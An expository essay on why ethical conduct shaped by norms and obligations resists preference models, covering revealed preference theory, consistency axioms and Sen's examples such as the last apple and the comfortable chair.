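# Why ethical action under norms and obligations resists preference models

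## Preference models, norms and obligations: the basic concepts

A preference model represents a person by a ranking of the things she could do or have, and treats her as choosing the highest-ranked option available. Economists use such models to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy makes them better off. Some moral philosophers go further and hold that satisfying people's preferences is the only thing valuable in itself.

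Much conduct seems to come from something other than preference. People wait in queues, keep promises that have become inconvenient, and stay out of decisions in which a relative has a stake. Many would say they do so because they have to, whatever they think of the result. Critics of preference models, most prominently the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, argue that the models misdescribe such conduct, or leave out much of what an ethical judgement of it would depend on. Assessing this criticism requires a fairly exact idea of what a preference model contains.

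### From choices to rankings

A menu is the set of options open to a person on one occasion. A person's choice function gives the option or options she would choose from each menu, including menus she may never face. Suppose a café has coffee, tea and juice, and a customer takes exactly one drink. Her choice function covers what she would take from all three drinks and what she would take if the café had run out of any one of them.

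A preference ranking compares options two at a time. Suppose a person is ranking drinks. Her ranking is complete if, for any two drinks, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she likes coffee at least as well as tea and tea at least as well as juice, she also likes coffee at least as well as juice, and the same holds for any other three drinks. A ranking with both properties orders the drinks from best to worst, possibly with ties.

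A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. If the customer ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.5, because only the order matters. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that economists could not measure pleasure accurately and should only compare more and less. Utility in the modern sense therefore represents a ranking and is not a goal that people pursue.

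Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function, but some rankings of infinitely many options cannot. Gérard Debreu published the standard kind of counterexample in 1954, a ranking in which one quantity has absolute priority and a second matters only to break exact ties. A person who treated some duty as absolute might well rank options this way.

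In the models described so far, choices follow from a ranking. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, contrasts such models, which take preference as basic, with models that take choice as basic and treat the ranking as a formal summary of it. In the second kind, if the customer takes coffee when she could have had tea, economists call coffee "revealed preferred" to tea. A revealed preference is a ranking constructed from her choices, which is possible only if those choices are consistent.

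Contraction consistency, which Sen calls property alpha, requires that if a person chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. Someone who picks coffee from coffee, tea and juice must also pick coffee from coffee and tea. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that if a person picks exactly one option from every menu formed from a finite set, her choices fit some ranking if and only if they satisfy contraction consistency.

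Choices made from a strict ranking satisfy contraction consistency, because the best of three drinks is still the best after one of the others is removed. The converse also holds. Suppose the customer chooses coffee over tea and tea over juice when offered each pair. From all three drinks she cannot choose tea, because contraction consistency would then require her to choose tea over coffee. Nor can she choose juice, because she would then have to choose juice over tea. She must therefore choose coffee, so she also chooses coffee over juice, and her pairwise choices are transitive. By contraction consistency, whatever she chooses from a larger menu she also chooses over each alternative in a pair, so the ranking given by her pairwise choices reproduces all her choices.

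In the café example, there are three menus of two drinks and one menu of three, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Contraction consistency rules out eighteen of them. The other six each fit a strict ranking, one for each order of the three drinks, and the condition gives no reason to think any of them more sensible or more decent than another.

Rubinstein and Salant also explain what a violation means in practice. Suppose a customer picks coffee when offered coffee, tea and juice together, but tea when offered only coffee and tea. If the waiter first asks whether she wants juice and, when she declines, offers the other two, she gets tea instead of coffee. Her drink therefore depends on the order of the questions. Sen argues that social norms can lead perfectly reasonable people into the same pattern, even though it looks like a defect.

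When a person may find several options equally eligible, economists use a somewhat stronger condition than contraction consistency, called the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if she chooses x from a menu containing y, she chooses y from any menu containing x only if she also chooses x there. The two conditions are equivalent when she always chooses a single option.

Paul Samuelson introduced the weak axiom in 1938 for consumers' purchases, where the menu is the set of baskets of goods that a shopper can afford at given prices. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded a second, she must not buy the second when she could still afford the first. Budgets do not present every pair of baskets as a menu of its own, and for purchases the weak axiom alone does not guarantee a transitive ranking. According to the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference*, Hendrik Houthakker's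 strong axiom, which also excludes longer cycles of revealed preference, is necessary and sufficient for a consumer's demand to fit a ranking.

A ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices from every menu is complete by construction, whether or not the person can compare the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or of one friend. If she has to act, she will do something, and the observer will record it as a preference. Moral philosophers would more naturally describe her as facing a dilemma.

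### Three claims about people who choose

People who argue about "economic man" tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true while another is false: that people are self-interested, that they choose the option that comes highest in some ranking, and that a preference is only a pattern in choices.

The claim of self-interest concerns what people care about, and the formal conditions don't imply it. A customer who always leaves the coffee for her colleagues satisfies contraction consistency just as well as one who always takes it. Economists have also relaxed the claim. Osmani credits Gary Becker with bringing altruism systematically into the utility function, but notes that Becker's altruists still aim at their own welfare, which now depends on how others fare.

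To say that people maximise some ranking is to say only that their choices are consistent with one. Both a saint and a miser can maximise in this sense. Rubinstein and Salant describe a stranger case, a man who has a clear idea of what would make him happy but, through some mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses what makes him least happy. His choices are consistent and fit a ranking, but that ranking is the reverse of what he wants.

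How to interpret this man's choices depends on what a preference is. On the behavioural interpretation, a preference is only a pattern in actual or possible choices, so the upside-down ranking is his preference in the economist's sense. On the mental interpretation, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause and explain choices, and his choices are a poor guide to it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences on the mental view to electrons, which nobody observes directly, although scientists who posit them mean to refer to something real. Rubinstein and Salant think it absurd to treat the man's behavioural ranking as an indication of his well-being.

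They also give a more ordinary example. A manager receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile, ignores the contents and picks whichever candidate's file is on top. That is candidate A, so an observer concludes that she prefers A to B. The observer misidentifies the options before he infers anything about her preferences. Much of the later argument about norms concerns how to identify the options.

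The behavioural interpretation is the claim that preference is nothing beyond choice, and much of revealed preference theory can be done without it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this claim from two other things called revealed preference theory. One is a research programme, the body of techniques for deriving utility functions from data about choices. The other is the thesis that economists should use only choices as evidence. An economist who accepts this thesis, and so ignores surveys and brain scans, may still believe that the choices she studies reflect a state of mind. Beck also points out that the behavioural interpretation applies only to how economists use the word "preference" in their work. An economist who holds it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would mean, as long as she keeps the two uses separate.

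Writers often trace the behavioural interpretation to Samuelson's 1938 paper, in which he spoke of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". But Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student at Harvard and concludes that he favoured a theory of choice based on ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, and that it is misleading to picture him as determined to rid economics of the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely declined to follow the radical proposal of 1938, but Beck says that many of them endorse behaviourism about preference. The view's defenders include Thoma (2020), whose *In defence of revealed preference theory* allows mental states a limited role in describing the options but keeps an essentially behavioural account of preference itself.

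### Norms, obligations and ethical appraisal

A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group accepts and expects its members to follow. Queueing is a norm in places where people who wait their turn expect others to wait too and object when they don't. Carrying an umbrella in a rainy city is common behaviour but not a norm, because nobody resents a neighbour who would rather get wet.

A role obligation is a duty that a person has because of a position, such as doctor, trustee or parent. A trustee must manage a fund for the good of its beneficiary, but her neighbour has no such duty, even if he understands investments better.

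A moral obligation is a requirement that is wrong to breach without some justification or excuse. It still binds a person who would rather do something else. On most views, it also does not depend on local custom. Someone who finds an injured stranger on an empty road, for example, ought to call for help even where no local rule requires it. Moral relativists would dispute this independence from custom.

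These requirements often coincide, as when a doctor keeps a patient's secret, but they can also differ. If the staff of a hospital expect one another to keep quiet about surgical errors, and shun anyone who talks, a norm of silence is in force there. Most people would say that this norm is not justified, meaning that there are not good enough reasons for people to have it and abide by it. Conversely, a norm that surgeons report their own errors may be justified even in a hospital where nobody follows it or expects anyone to.

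A social scientist can discover that a norm is in force by watching what people do, noting how they react to breaches, and asking them, but no amount of this evidence settles whether the norm is justified. Knowing the norm in force may be enough to predict what a surgeon will do, but it is not enough to judge her conduct, since the fact that everyone around her keeps quiet may explain her silence without excusing it.

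Suppose a trustee can put a child's inheritance into government bonds, a broad fund of shares, or a loan to her own brother. She buys the bonds. An observer who reads preferences from choices can infer that she ranks the bonds at least as high as the other two.

Someone appraising the trustee's conduct wants to know whether the act was permissible, obligatory or wrong. Perhaps buying the bonds and buying the shares were both permissible, though one was the better investment, and making the loan was wrong. If buying the shares had also been wrong because it was reckless, buying the bonds would have been obligatory. A ranking orders the options, but the order alone does not show which of them are permissible. The café's customer may rank juice last although there is nothing wrong with drinking it, and a trustee may rank a forbidden loan second.

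How people appraise her also depends on why she acted. She may have refused the loan because the money belongs to the child, because she feared an audit, or because she had quarrelled with her brother. The purchase and the ranking inferred from it are the same in all three cases, but most people would judge her differently in each. Defenders of preference models can fairly point out that an observer who could change the circumstances, by removing the auditor or reconciling her with her brother, would learn something about which reason moved her.

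An obligation also determines who can complain of being wronged when it is broken. If the trustee had lent the money to her brother, the child could have complained and demanded that she put things right. A stranger who read about the loan could disapprove, but the trustee would not have wronged him. The child's complaint might stand even if the brother repaid everything with generous interest and left the child richer than the bonds would have, because the complaint rests on what the trustee owed and to whom, which the account's final balance does not show.

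A ranking that reproduces every choice the trustee makes could predict her behaviour perfectly well. Sen and the defenders of preference models disagree about the more demanding question of whether a ranking inferred from choices, however many the observer sees, can represent what these ethical judgements depend on.

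## The case for defining preference by choice

The behavioural interpretation grew out of the theory of consumer demand. Economists of the early twentieth century derived their laws of demand from assumptions about utility, for instance that a shopper needs more and more cheese to make up for each further loaf of bread she gives up. But they had no accepted way to measure utility, and Beck thinks this was probably Samuelson's main reason for trying to do without it. Samuelson wanted to derive the same restrictions on demand from conditions on observable choices.

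Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and cheese £2 a piece, and a shopper spends £12 on four loaves and four pieces of cheese. The prices then swap, so her old basket still costs £12. If she now spends £12 on five loaves and two pieces of cheese, she violates the weak axiom, because she could have bought that basket for £9 at the old prices but chose the other one. The same is true of any other £12 basket with more than four loaves. An economist who assumes the weak axiom can therefore predict that she will buy no more bread than before, without assuming anything about her satisfaction.

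Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, gave the new theory the same implications for demand as the old one. Samuelson said that year that he had always wanted a theory with the full implications of utility theory but firmer foundations in what people can observe. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases.

In 1949 the British economist Ian Little argued that if a person behaves consistently, it must be possible to explain her behaviour "without reference to anything other than behaviour". This goes further than the results about demand, which allow economists to predict purchases without referring to utility but do not establish that a shopper's state of mind has no part in explaining what she buys.

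### The argument from prediction

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is the best-known recent defence of the behavioural interpretation. It responds to neuroeconomists, who hope to improve economic theory by studying what happens in the brain when people decide. Dietrich and List find three claims in the paper: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something.

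Gul and Pesendorfer start from the data economists have, which can at best "reveal what the agent wants (or has chosen) in a particular situation". An economist cannot measure a person's aversion to risk by physical examination, but might be able to infer it from her choices among insurance policies. If a neuroscientist proposes a new theory of such choices, economists can test any new predictions about what people will buy by observing their purchases. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that a theory that yields no new predictions of this kind adds nothing to economics.

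The argument for the behavioural interpretation then runs roughly as follows.

1. Economists ascribe preferences in order to predict what people will choose, especially when prices or the available options change.
2. Two accounts of a person that agree on what she would choose from every menu give the same predictions.
3. If two accounts give the same predictions, the difference between them is no part of economics.
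4. So an economist who ascribes a preference to someone is describing what she would choose and is making no claim about why.

Suppose a painter has promised to decorate a neighbour's flat on Saturday for £200, and someone else then offers her £350 for the same day. She keeps her promise. On the behavioural interpretation, this means she prefers keeping it and earning £200 to breaking it and earning £350. She may think she owes it to the neighbour, dread a quarrel, or hope for more work in the building. The interpretation allows for moral and selfish motives alike, so an economist does not have to decide which she has. If he learns that she would turn down £400 but accept £600, he knows that the lowest offer for which she would break the promise lies between those amounts, and he can use this to predict what she will do when pay in her trade goes up.

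Ken Binmore, a game theorist who defends a similar view in *Rational Decisions* (2008), warns against what he calls the causal utility fallacy, the mistake of thinking that people choose an option because it has a higher utility. For Binmore, the economist assigns the option a higher utility because people choose it. Critics sometimes complain that economists treat keeping a promise as a way of getting a warm feeling. Binmore can answer that the utility assigned to keeping the promise doesn't stand for a feeling, or for anything else the person who keeps it is trying to get.

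So saying that the painter prefers to keep her promise does not imply that she is selfish or better off for keeping it. She is £150 poorer and may have gained nothing in return. To infer her welfare from her choice, an economist would also have to assume that people choose what is good for them. Gul and Pesendorfer allow economists to ask whether an institution is efficient relative to people's revealed preferences, but according to Dietrich and List, they are sceptical of any welfare economics beyond this.

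No single choice can contradict this view, because whatever the painter does, the economist will say that she preferred it. But a claim about what she would choose from many menus can be false, as it would be if she turned down £400 one week and accepted £300 the next in what seemed to be the same circumstances. Binmore also requires that what a person wants should not depend on what she can get. The fox in Aesop's fable breaks this requirement when he decides that the grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. Sen argues that people who follow social norms often break it too, for better reasons.

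### Leaving the mind out

Thoma, the philosopher who has defended revealed preference theory in most detail in recent years, also points to practical advantages of treating the mind as a black box. Economists can keep economics clearly separate from psychology, avoid relying on psychological theories that may be false, and apply one model to people who decide in different ways, such as a painter who keeps her promises after long reflection and another who keeps them out of habit.

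Beck replies that economists can have all of this without behaviourism if they adopt functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A brake is whatever stops a car, and a mechanic can say that a car has brakes without knowing whether they are discs or drums. Similarly, an economist can treat a person's preference as a real state without saying how her brain realises it. This seems right, so the black box gives economists no reason to choose one interpretation over the other.

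In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma describes a person who drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, but tea on the day of an important meeting because coffee would make her nervous. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist has to rank fine-grained options such as "coffee with no meeting" and "tea before a meeting". The coffee drinker probably has no such ranking in mind. On an ordinary day she just thinks that she likes coffee, without considering meetings. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economists' models are too detailed to be the desires people ordinarily cite to explain their actions, and that there is little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose.

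The painter's case is much the same. An economist's model of her would rank every combination of job, pay and promise, although she thought only that she had given her word. Beck answers that a preference need not be a conscious thought and can be the whole mechanism that would lead a person to choose coffee on one day and tea on another. Thoma anticipates this reply and says that calling the mechanism a preference explains nothing further. Beck disagrees, arguing that an observer who has watched only ordinary days may ascribe a preference for coffee on all occasions, which fits everything he has seen but is false as a claim about the mechanism.

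Beck's point is an objection to a behaviourist who counts only actual choices. One who counts possible choices can also say that the observer is wrong, because the person would choose tea before a meeting. But something about her must make that true. Guala develops this idea in *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental* (2019), where he regards preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases, much as glass and dry biscuit can both be fragile. He thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to commit to a view of what preferences are.

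### The objection from belief

Suppose a guest at a party drinks a glass of poison, believing it to be wine, instead of the glass of water beside it. An observer who knows what is in both glasses and infers her preferences only from her choice will conclude that she prefers poison to water. If he then predicts that she would choose the poison again with labels on the glasses, he will almost certainly be wrong. The labels would change her belief and her choice, but not her preferences. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has used mistakes of this kind since 2000 to argue that choices reveal preferences only given the chooser's beliefs. If he is right, a preference cannot be just a pattern in choices.

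The problem is easy to miss in demand theory because, as Beck notes, models of consumers usually assume that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. It is clearer in game theory, where a player chooses only a strategy and the outcome also depends on what others do. Beck borrows an example from Guala about two neighbours, Tony and Vince, neither of whom gives money for a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but believes that nobody else will pay, while Vince hates fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. A behaviourist can distinguish them by what each would do if the others paid, but Tony would act differently only if he believed that the others were going to pay.

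The obvious reply is to count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. The guest then prefers to drink from that glass in circumstances where she believes it holds wine. Guala objects that this reply uses the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to eliminate.

Behaviourists could try to infer the beliefs from choices as well. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's choices among bets satisfy certain conditions, an observer can derive both a utility function and a set of probabilities from them. Suppose someone offers the guest a choice between £10 if the glass holds wine and £10 if it holds poison. If she takes the bet on wine, she presumably thinks wine more likely, provided £10 is worth the same to her in either case. But if she mishears the terms, her choice will mislead the observer as her choice of glass did, so he still has to make an assumption about how she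 sees her options.

Thoma allows such assumptions in the description of options but not in her account of preference, a position she calls "limited mentalism". Beck reports that Thoma sets two conditions on the description. It must be consistent with what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature the person perceives in the situation if her belief about whether it is present would, on some occasion, change her choice.

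Under these conditions, the guest chose a glass of wine over a glass of water. The economist records a preference for wine and can sensibly use it to predict what she will drink at the next party. He leaves out the shape of the glass if it would never affect her choice. He does not need to consider whether she wanted the taste or the alcohol, and Thoma says he can avoid any commitment to the "motivating factors that bring about choice".

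The political scientist Keith Dowding had defended a similar position in *Revealed Preference and External Reference* (2002). The title alludes to Sen's argument that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims. Dowding accepts that observers need more than the choices themselves to interpret them, but he denies that this discredits revealed preference as a way to attribute preferences to people. On such a view, the observer at the party should work out what the guest could have known about the glass before he says what she preferred, and he can do so without direct access to her mind.

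Beck thinks that Thoma's second condition implicitly reintroduces motives. He argues that a feature affects what someone chooses because her preferences or motives respond to it, so an economist who looks for the features that affect her choice is looking for what motivates her. He has a point, since a motive is the natural explanation of why the feature matters, but the condition itself concerns only beliefs and choices. An economist could apply it by changing what people believe about a drink and seeing whether they still take it, without knowing why they do. Thoma's answer therefore seems to handle the poison example, although an economist who adopts it gives up Little's hope of explaining behaviour by behaviour alone. The answer also departs from the usual practice of treating options as things that exist independently of what the chooser thinks of them.

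### Evidence and explanation

Dietrich and List object to the behavioural interpretation on more general grounds. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories concern the people who used them. The evidence available to a science also grows, as when physicists detected the Higgs boson, which they had previously known only from theory. Dietrich and List see no reason in principle why economists should not use what people say about their choices, or measurements of their brains, if these prove informative.

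Schipper's *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) argues that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because standard theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal. An Econlib commentary (2006) partly sides with Gul and Pesendorfer. It accepts that findings about one subject cannot refute a theory about a wholly different one, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that the two economists almost treat economics as separate from psychology by definition.

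Dietrich and List's argument for the mental interpretation has three premises. The best theories of economic decisions include things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, people should provisionally accept that the things in their best theories are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. And economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real states of mind.

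A behaviourist is likely to resist the first premise. He may say that a utility function only summarises what people would choose, just as statisticians talk about the average family and its 1.8 children without supposing that any such family exists. Dietrich and List concede that the dispute matters little in the simplest case, where a person's choices from every menu fit exactly one ranking, and that one might regard the remaining question as mainly metaphysical. They think the dispute matters in practice when several explanations fit the same choices, because those explanations can lead to different predictions about new situations.

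The painter's possible motives could lead to different choices if the neighbour emigrates before Saturday, still wants the flat decorated, and will never be able to check the work or complain about it. A painter who cares about her reputation may then take the £350, while one who thinks she owes the work will probably still do it. Gul and Pesendorfer could fairly reply that these are differences in choice, so the two accounts of the painter never agreed on every menu and step 2 of their argument stands. But no economist observes choices from every menu. In a passage that Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual procedure as fitting a utility function to the choices economists have seen and using it to infer the rest. An economist who has only seen the painter deal with neighbours who stay has to guess what will matter to her when one leaves, and he will probably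 guess better if he has some idea why she keeps her word.

Another worry is that preferences cannot explain anything on the behavioural interpretation. Saying that the painter kept her promise because she preferred to would just mean that she kept it because she kept it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that economists should replace the view of explanation behind this objection with a unificationist one, on which, roughly, a theory explains by bringing many different facts under a few general patterns. The painter's preference would then explain her refusals of £350, £380 and £400 by bringing them under one pattern.

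Beck argues that economists often want causal explanations as well. If a person prefers coffee to tea, standard theory implies that she also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. On the mental interpretation, a single state of mind can produce both choices. If someone jogs her arm so that she points at tea by accident, nobody would expect this to change which coin toss she wants. Changing that would require changing whatever produces her choices, and Beck thinks economists who cite preferences as causes mean something of this sort. A behaviourist can still use preferences to predict and to unify, but not to give this kind of causal explanation.

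### What the view needs to show about norms

Unlike the guest who drank the poison, who was mistaken about what was in her glass, the painter makes no mistake. But an observer who describes her options only as £200 or £350 for a day's work will misunderstand her, because she takes the higher pay on most Saturdays but not on this one. Under Thoma's conditions, the description of her options should include the promise, because she believes she made it and would have chosen differently if she didn't.

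A defender of the behavioural interpretation might try to predict such choices from options described without appeal to the norm. He would list the words the painter spoke to her neighbour and what people are likely to do if she stays away, without calling the words a promise. He would then have to predict her choice correctly when she has spoken the same words but considers herself free, perhaps because the neighbour lied to her about the job, and when she considers herself bound even though nobody would ever find out if she stayed away.

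Alternatively, he can leave the promise in the description and argue that it does no harm. He would be reporting that the painter believes she has made a promise, just as he reported that the guest believed her glass held wine, without endorsing the rule that people should keep promises or explaining why she follows it. But he needs to be able to say, before she chooses, which norms will affect her choice and when. If he adds a norm only after a choice has surprised him, he can make any choices fit some ranking without having predicted any of them.

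## Sen's argument that norms make choice depend on the menu and the chooser

The painter who keeps her promise need not violate any consistency condition, as long as the observer includes the promise when describing her options. Sen's examples are harder for preference models to accommodate, because the person in them follows an ordinary rule of good manners, and this makes her choices inconsistent with any single ranking of the things she could take.

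### The last apple

At the end of a dinner, the fruit basket reaches a guest with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples in the basket, she would have taken one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, uses a case of this kind in which x is taking nothing, y is taking the apple and z is taking a second apple. If C(S) stands for what the guest chooses from menu S, then

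C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These two choices violate contraction consistency because the guest chooses y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. They therefore also violate the weak axiom, and hence the strong axiom.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, consider a condition weaker than any of these, which requires only that adding options to a menu never turns a strict revealed preference for x over y into one for y over x. Adding the second apple violates even this condition. It does so even if the apples are equally good and the guest would be happy with either, since she would still be willing to take y from the larger menu but not from the smaller.

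Sen does not conclude that the guest is irrational, because choices are not statements. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other, but taking nothing on one occasion and taking an apple on another do so only if each act expresses a claim, for instance that nothing is better than an apple and that an apple is better than nothing. This interpretation assumes that the guest wants the best thing for herself and doesn't care what else is in the basket. If we assume instead that she wants fruit but will not take the last piece, her choices are what we should expect.

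Sen therefore calls the idea of internal consistency of choice "essentially confused". He holds that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to choice, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answers yes. Economists who give up the idea need not give up the results they proved with it. The 1993 paper extends Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about collective decisions to a setting with no condition of internal consistency.

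Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, supports Sen with a thought experiment in which the guest has a twin with the same beliefs but no concern for manners. The twin likes apples, takes one when there are two, and leaves the apple when there is only one, for no reason she could give. Her choices seem incoherent and the guest's do not, although their choice functions are identical.

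A behaviourist could reply that the twins would behave differently in some situation. Someone who cared nothing for manners would surely take the last apple if she were alone in the house, and if she would not take it in any situation, it is unclear in what sense she is indifferent to them. The reply is reasonable, but it requires the observer to treat an apple in an empty house and an apple at a dinner party as different cases. He would be unlikely to compare them unless he already suspected that her restraint had something to do with other people.

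### Rules that refer to the menu

The rule against taking the last piece of fruit has to mention what else is in the basket. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call such a rule a menu-dependent criterion. This rule leads to violations of contraction consistency only when a single piece is left, but other rules of politeness do so more often. Baccelli develops Sen's example of a guest who likes cake and always takes the second-largest slice. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. If someone adds a large slice, she takes the medium one, and if someone then adds an enormous slice, she takes the large one. Each addition produces another violation, but anyone who watched her for an evening could work out her rule.

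Standards of fairness can have the same effect. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described an arbitrator who chooses among possible settlements between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most she could have got. In a simplified version, he has £10 to divide and tries to make the two shortfalls equal. If every division is possible, each person could have got £10, so he gives them £5 each. Now suppose the first person cannot receive more than £5. The equal division is still possible, but it would give the first person the most she could get and leave the second £5 short. To make the shortfalls equal, the arbitrator has to give £2.50 to the first person and £7.50 to the second.

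Not everyone would accept this as fair. John Nash's bargaining solution satisfies contraction consistency and would leave the division at £5 each, on the principle that removing divisions the arbitrator would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. Whether it should is a question about fairness. Critics can argue that the arbitrator has the wrong standard, but the fact that his two choices violate an axiom is not enough to show this.

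In another group of Sen's cases, an option matters because a person can turn it down. Someone fasting for a cause may eat nothing when there is plenty of food, but accept a little when that is all there is, because going without no longer has the same point. Baccelli finds a clearer example in Sen's later work. A reader living under an authoritarian government reads the official newspaper while a dissident one is also on sale, but reads nothing once the government has banned the dissident paper. She was not going to buy the dissident paper, but she objects to somebody else making the choice for her.

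Baccelli argues that such people care mainly about which menu they have. If the reader could choose between a newsstand with both papers and one with only the official paper, she would go to the one with both. Her choices among newsstands could then satisfy contraction consistency even though her choices among papers do not. This seems a good account of the reader, but it doesn't easily explain the guest's choice about the apple, since the guest is not protesting against anyone who limited her options.

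### Menus that carry information

The same formal pattern can occur without a rule that refers to the menu. Suppose a woman would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu makes her reject tea, although she wants no cocaine. Sen says that the menu has "epistemic value" here, meaning that she learns something from it about the man who is inviting her.

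Luce and Raiffa had given a similar example. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish because he suspects the cook would ruin a steak. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs. In the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve these, so he changes his order to steak.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to explain the tea case with one fixed ranking. The woman ranks four consequences, from best to worst: tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house with cocaine, and taking cocaine. When the man offers only tea, she does not know which sort of house it is, but thinks the risk small enough to accept. When he offers cocaine as well, she knows the house has cocaine, so she prefers staying at home to either offer. Only her beliefs have changed, not her ranking of the consequences. The case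 therefore resembles that of the party guest who drank poison believing it was wine.

The woman does not want to have tea with people who use cocaine, and she can state this standard without mentioning any menu. The menu affects only what she knows about whether an option meets it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this kind of menu-dependent information from menu-dependent criteria.

Baccelli's objection to the tea case suggests a test, which is to change the order of the menus. If the man first offers the woman tea or cocaine and the next day invites her for tea only, she will stay at home both times, because she remembers what she learned. Baccelli argues that a choice function should describe a person who already has all the information from her menus, and that the violation then disappears. He grants that this assumes a single real situation behind all the menus. If the invitations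 came from two different strangers, she would still be ignorant about one of them, and the violation would remain. For the dinner guest, by contrast, the order of the baskets makes no difference. She learns nothing about the first apple from the second, and she would leave a single apple alone however much she knew about it.

Norms also differ from framing effects, in which a person chooses differently from the same menu because the description changes. A patient might agree to an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive but refuse one that kills 10 per cent. The operations are equally dangerous, and most people who noticed this would want to give the same answer both times. The dinner guest, by contrast, chooses from two baskets with different contents, and she could compare them and stand by both choices.

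The two cases can be hard to distinguish from choices alone when an error involves a real change in the menu. Shops sometimes make a product look like a bargain by placing a worse one beside it at the same price. Suppose a shopper buys a cheap kettle (x) rather than an expensive one (y), but buys the expensive one when the shop also displays a worse kettle at the same high price (z). She chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, as the dinner guest does. If someone explained the trick, she might well feel she had made a mistake, whereas the guest already knows why she left the apple and has nothing to correct.

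### Whether the axiom has exceptions

Baccelli finds two claims in Sen's article. The first is that for every formal condition of consistency, there are cases in which a reasonable person violates it. The second is that such a condition binds only under some assumption about what the person prefers. Baccelli accepts the second claim but doubts the first.

His doubt rests on how the chooser sees the options. The guest who likes cake thinks of the slices as the largest, the second-largest and so on, rather than as 80 or 120 grams. Under that description, she always makes the same choice, so she satisfies contraction consistency. Likewise, the guest at the fruit basket sees taking the last apple as different from taking one when another remains. Philosophers and economists often call this redescription, and some critics fear that it could make any choice consistent.

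In the cake case the redescription seems natural, but it also makes the axiom easier to satisfy. A plate cannot hold a largest and a third-largest slice without a second-largest, so there are fewer menus on which the guest could violate the axiom. More importantly, an observer has to know her rule before he can tell that a slice's size relative to the others matters and, say, its side of the plate does not. Baccelli therefore thinks redescription strengthens Sen's second claim, because the chooser's preferences help determine what the options are as well as how she ranks them.

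Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach much the same conclusion through a formal argument. In their general framework, an observer treats taking an apple from two different baskets as the same act only if the baskets do not differ in any way that matters to the chooser's criteria. This removes the guest's inconsistency, but they insist that it does not detract from Sen's basic argument, because the observer has to consult the guest's motives and objectives to know which differences matter. A defender of the behavioural interpretation could accept all this and still say, roughly as Thoma does, that the guest's motives help only to describe her options, but he would have given up the idea that consistency is a property of choices alone.

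### The comfortable chair

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a guest who arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit in it, but when the choice is hers, she leaves it for someone else and takes a harder one.

Sen uses the term "culmination outcome" for the bare result, such as who ends up in which chair, and "comprehensive outcome" for the result together with the process that led to it, including who made the choice. If a guest ends up in the comfortable chair, the culmination outcome is the same whether the host insisted she take it or she hurried over to it, but the comprehensive outcome is different. Her attitude to the result depends on who makes the choice, which Sen calls chooser dependence.

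The same guest would probably be happy if the host insisted that she have the last apple. The norm is against taking it, not eating it, so her ranking of x and y depends on both the chooser and the menu. When she chooses from {x, y}, she ranks taking nothing first. She ranks the apple first if the host chooses for her, or if she chooses for herself and the basket holds another apple. A ranking that covered all three situations would need two labels, one for the chooser and one for the menu.

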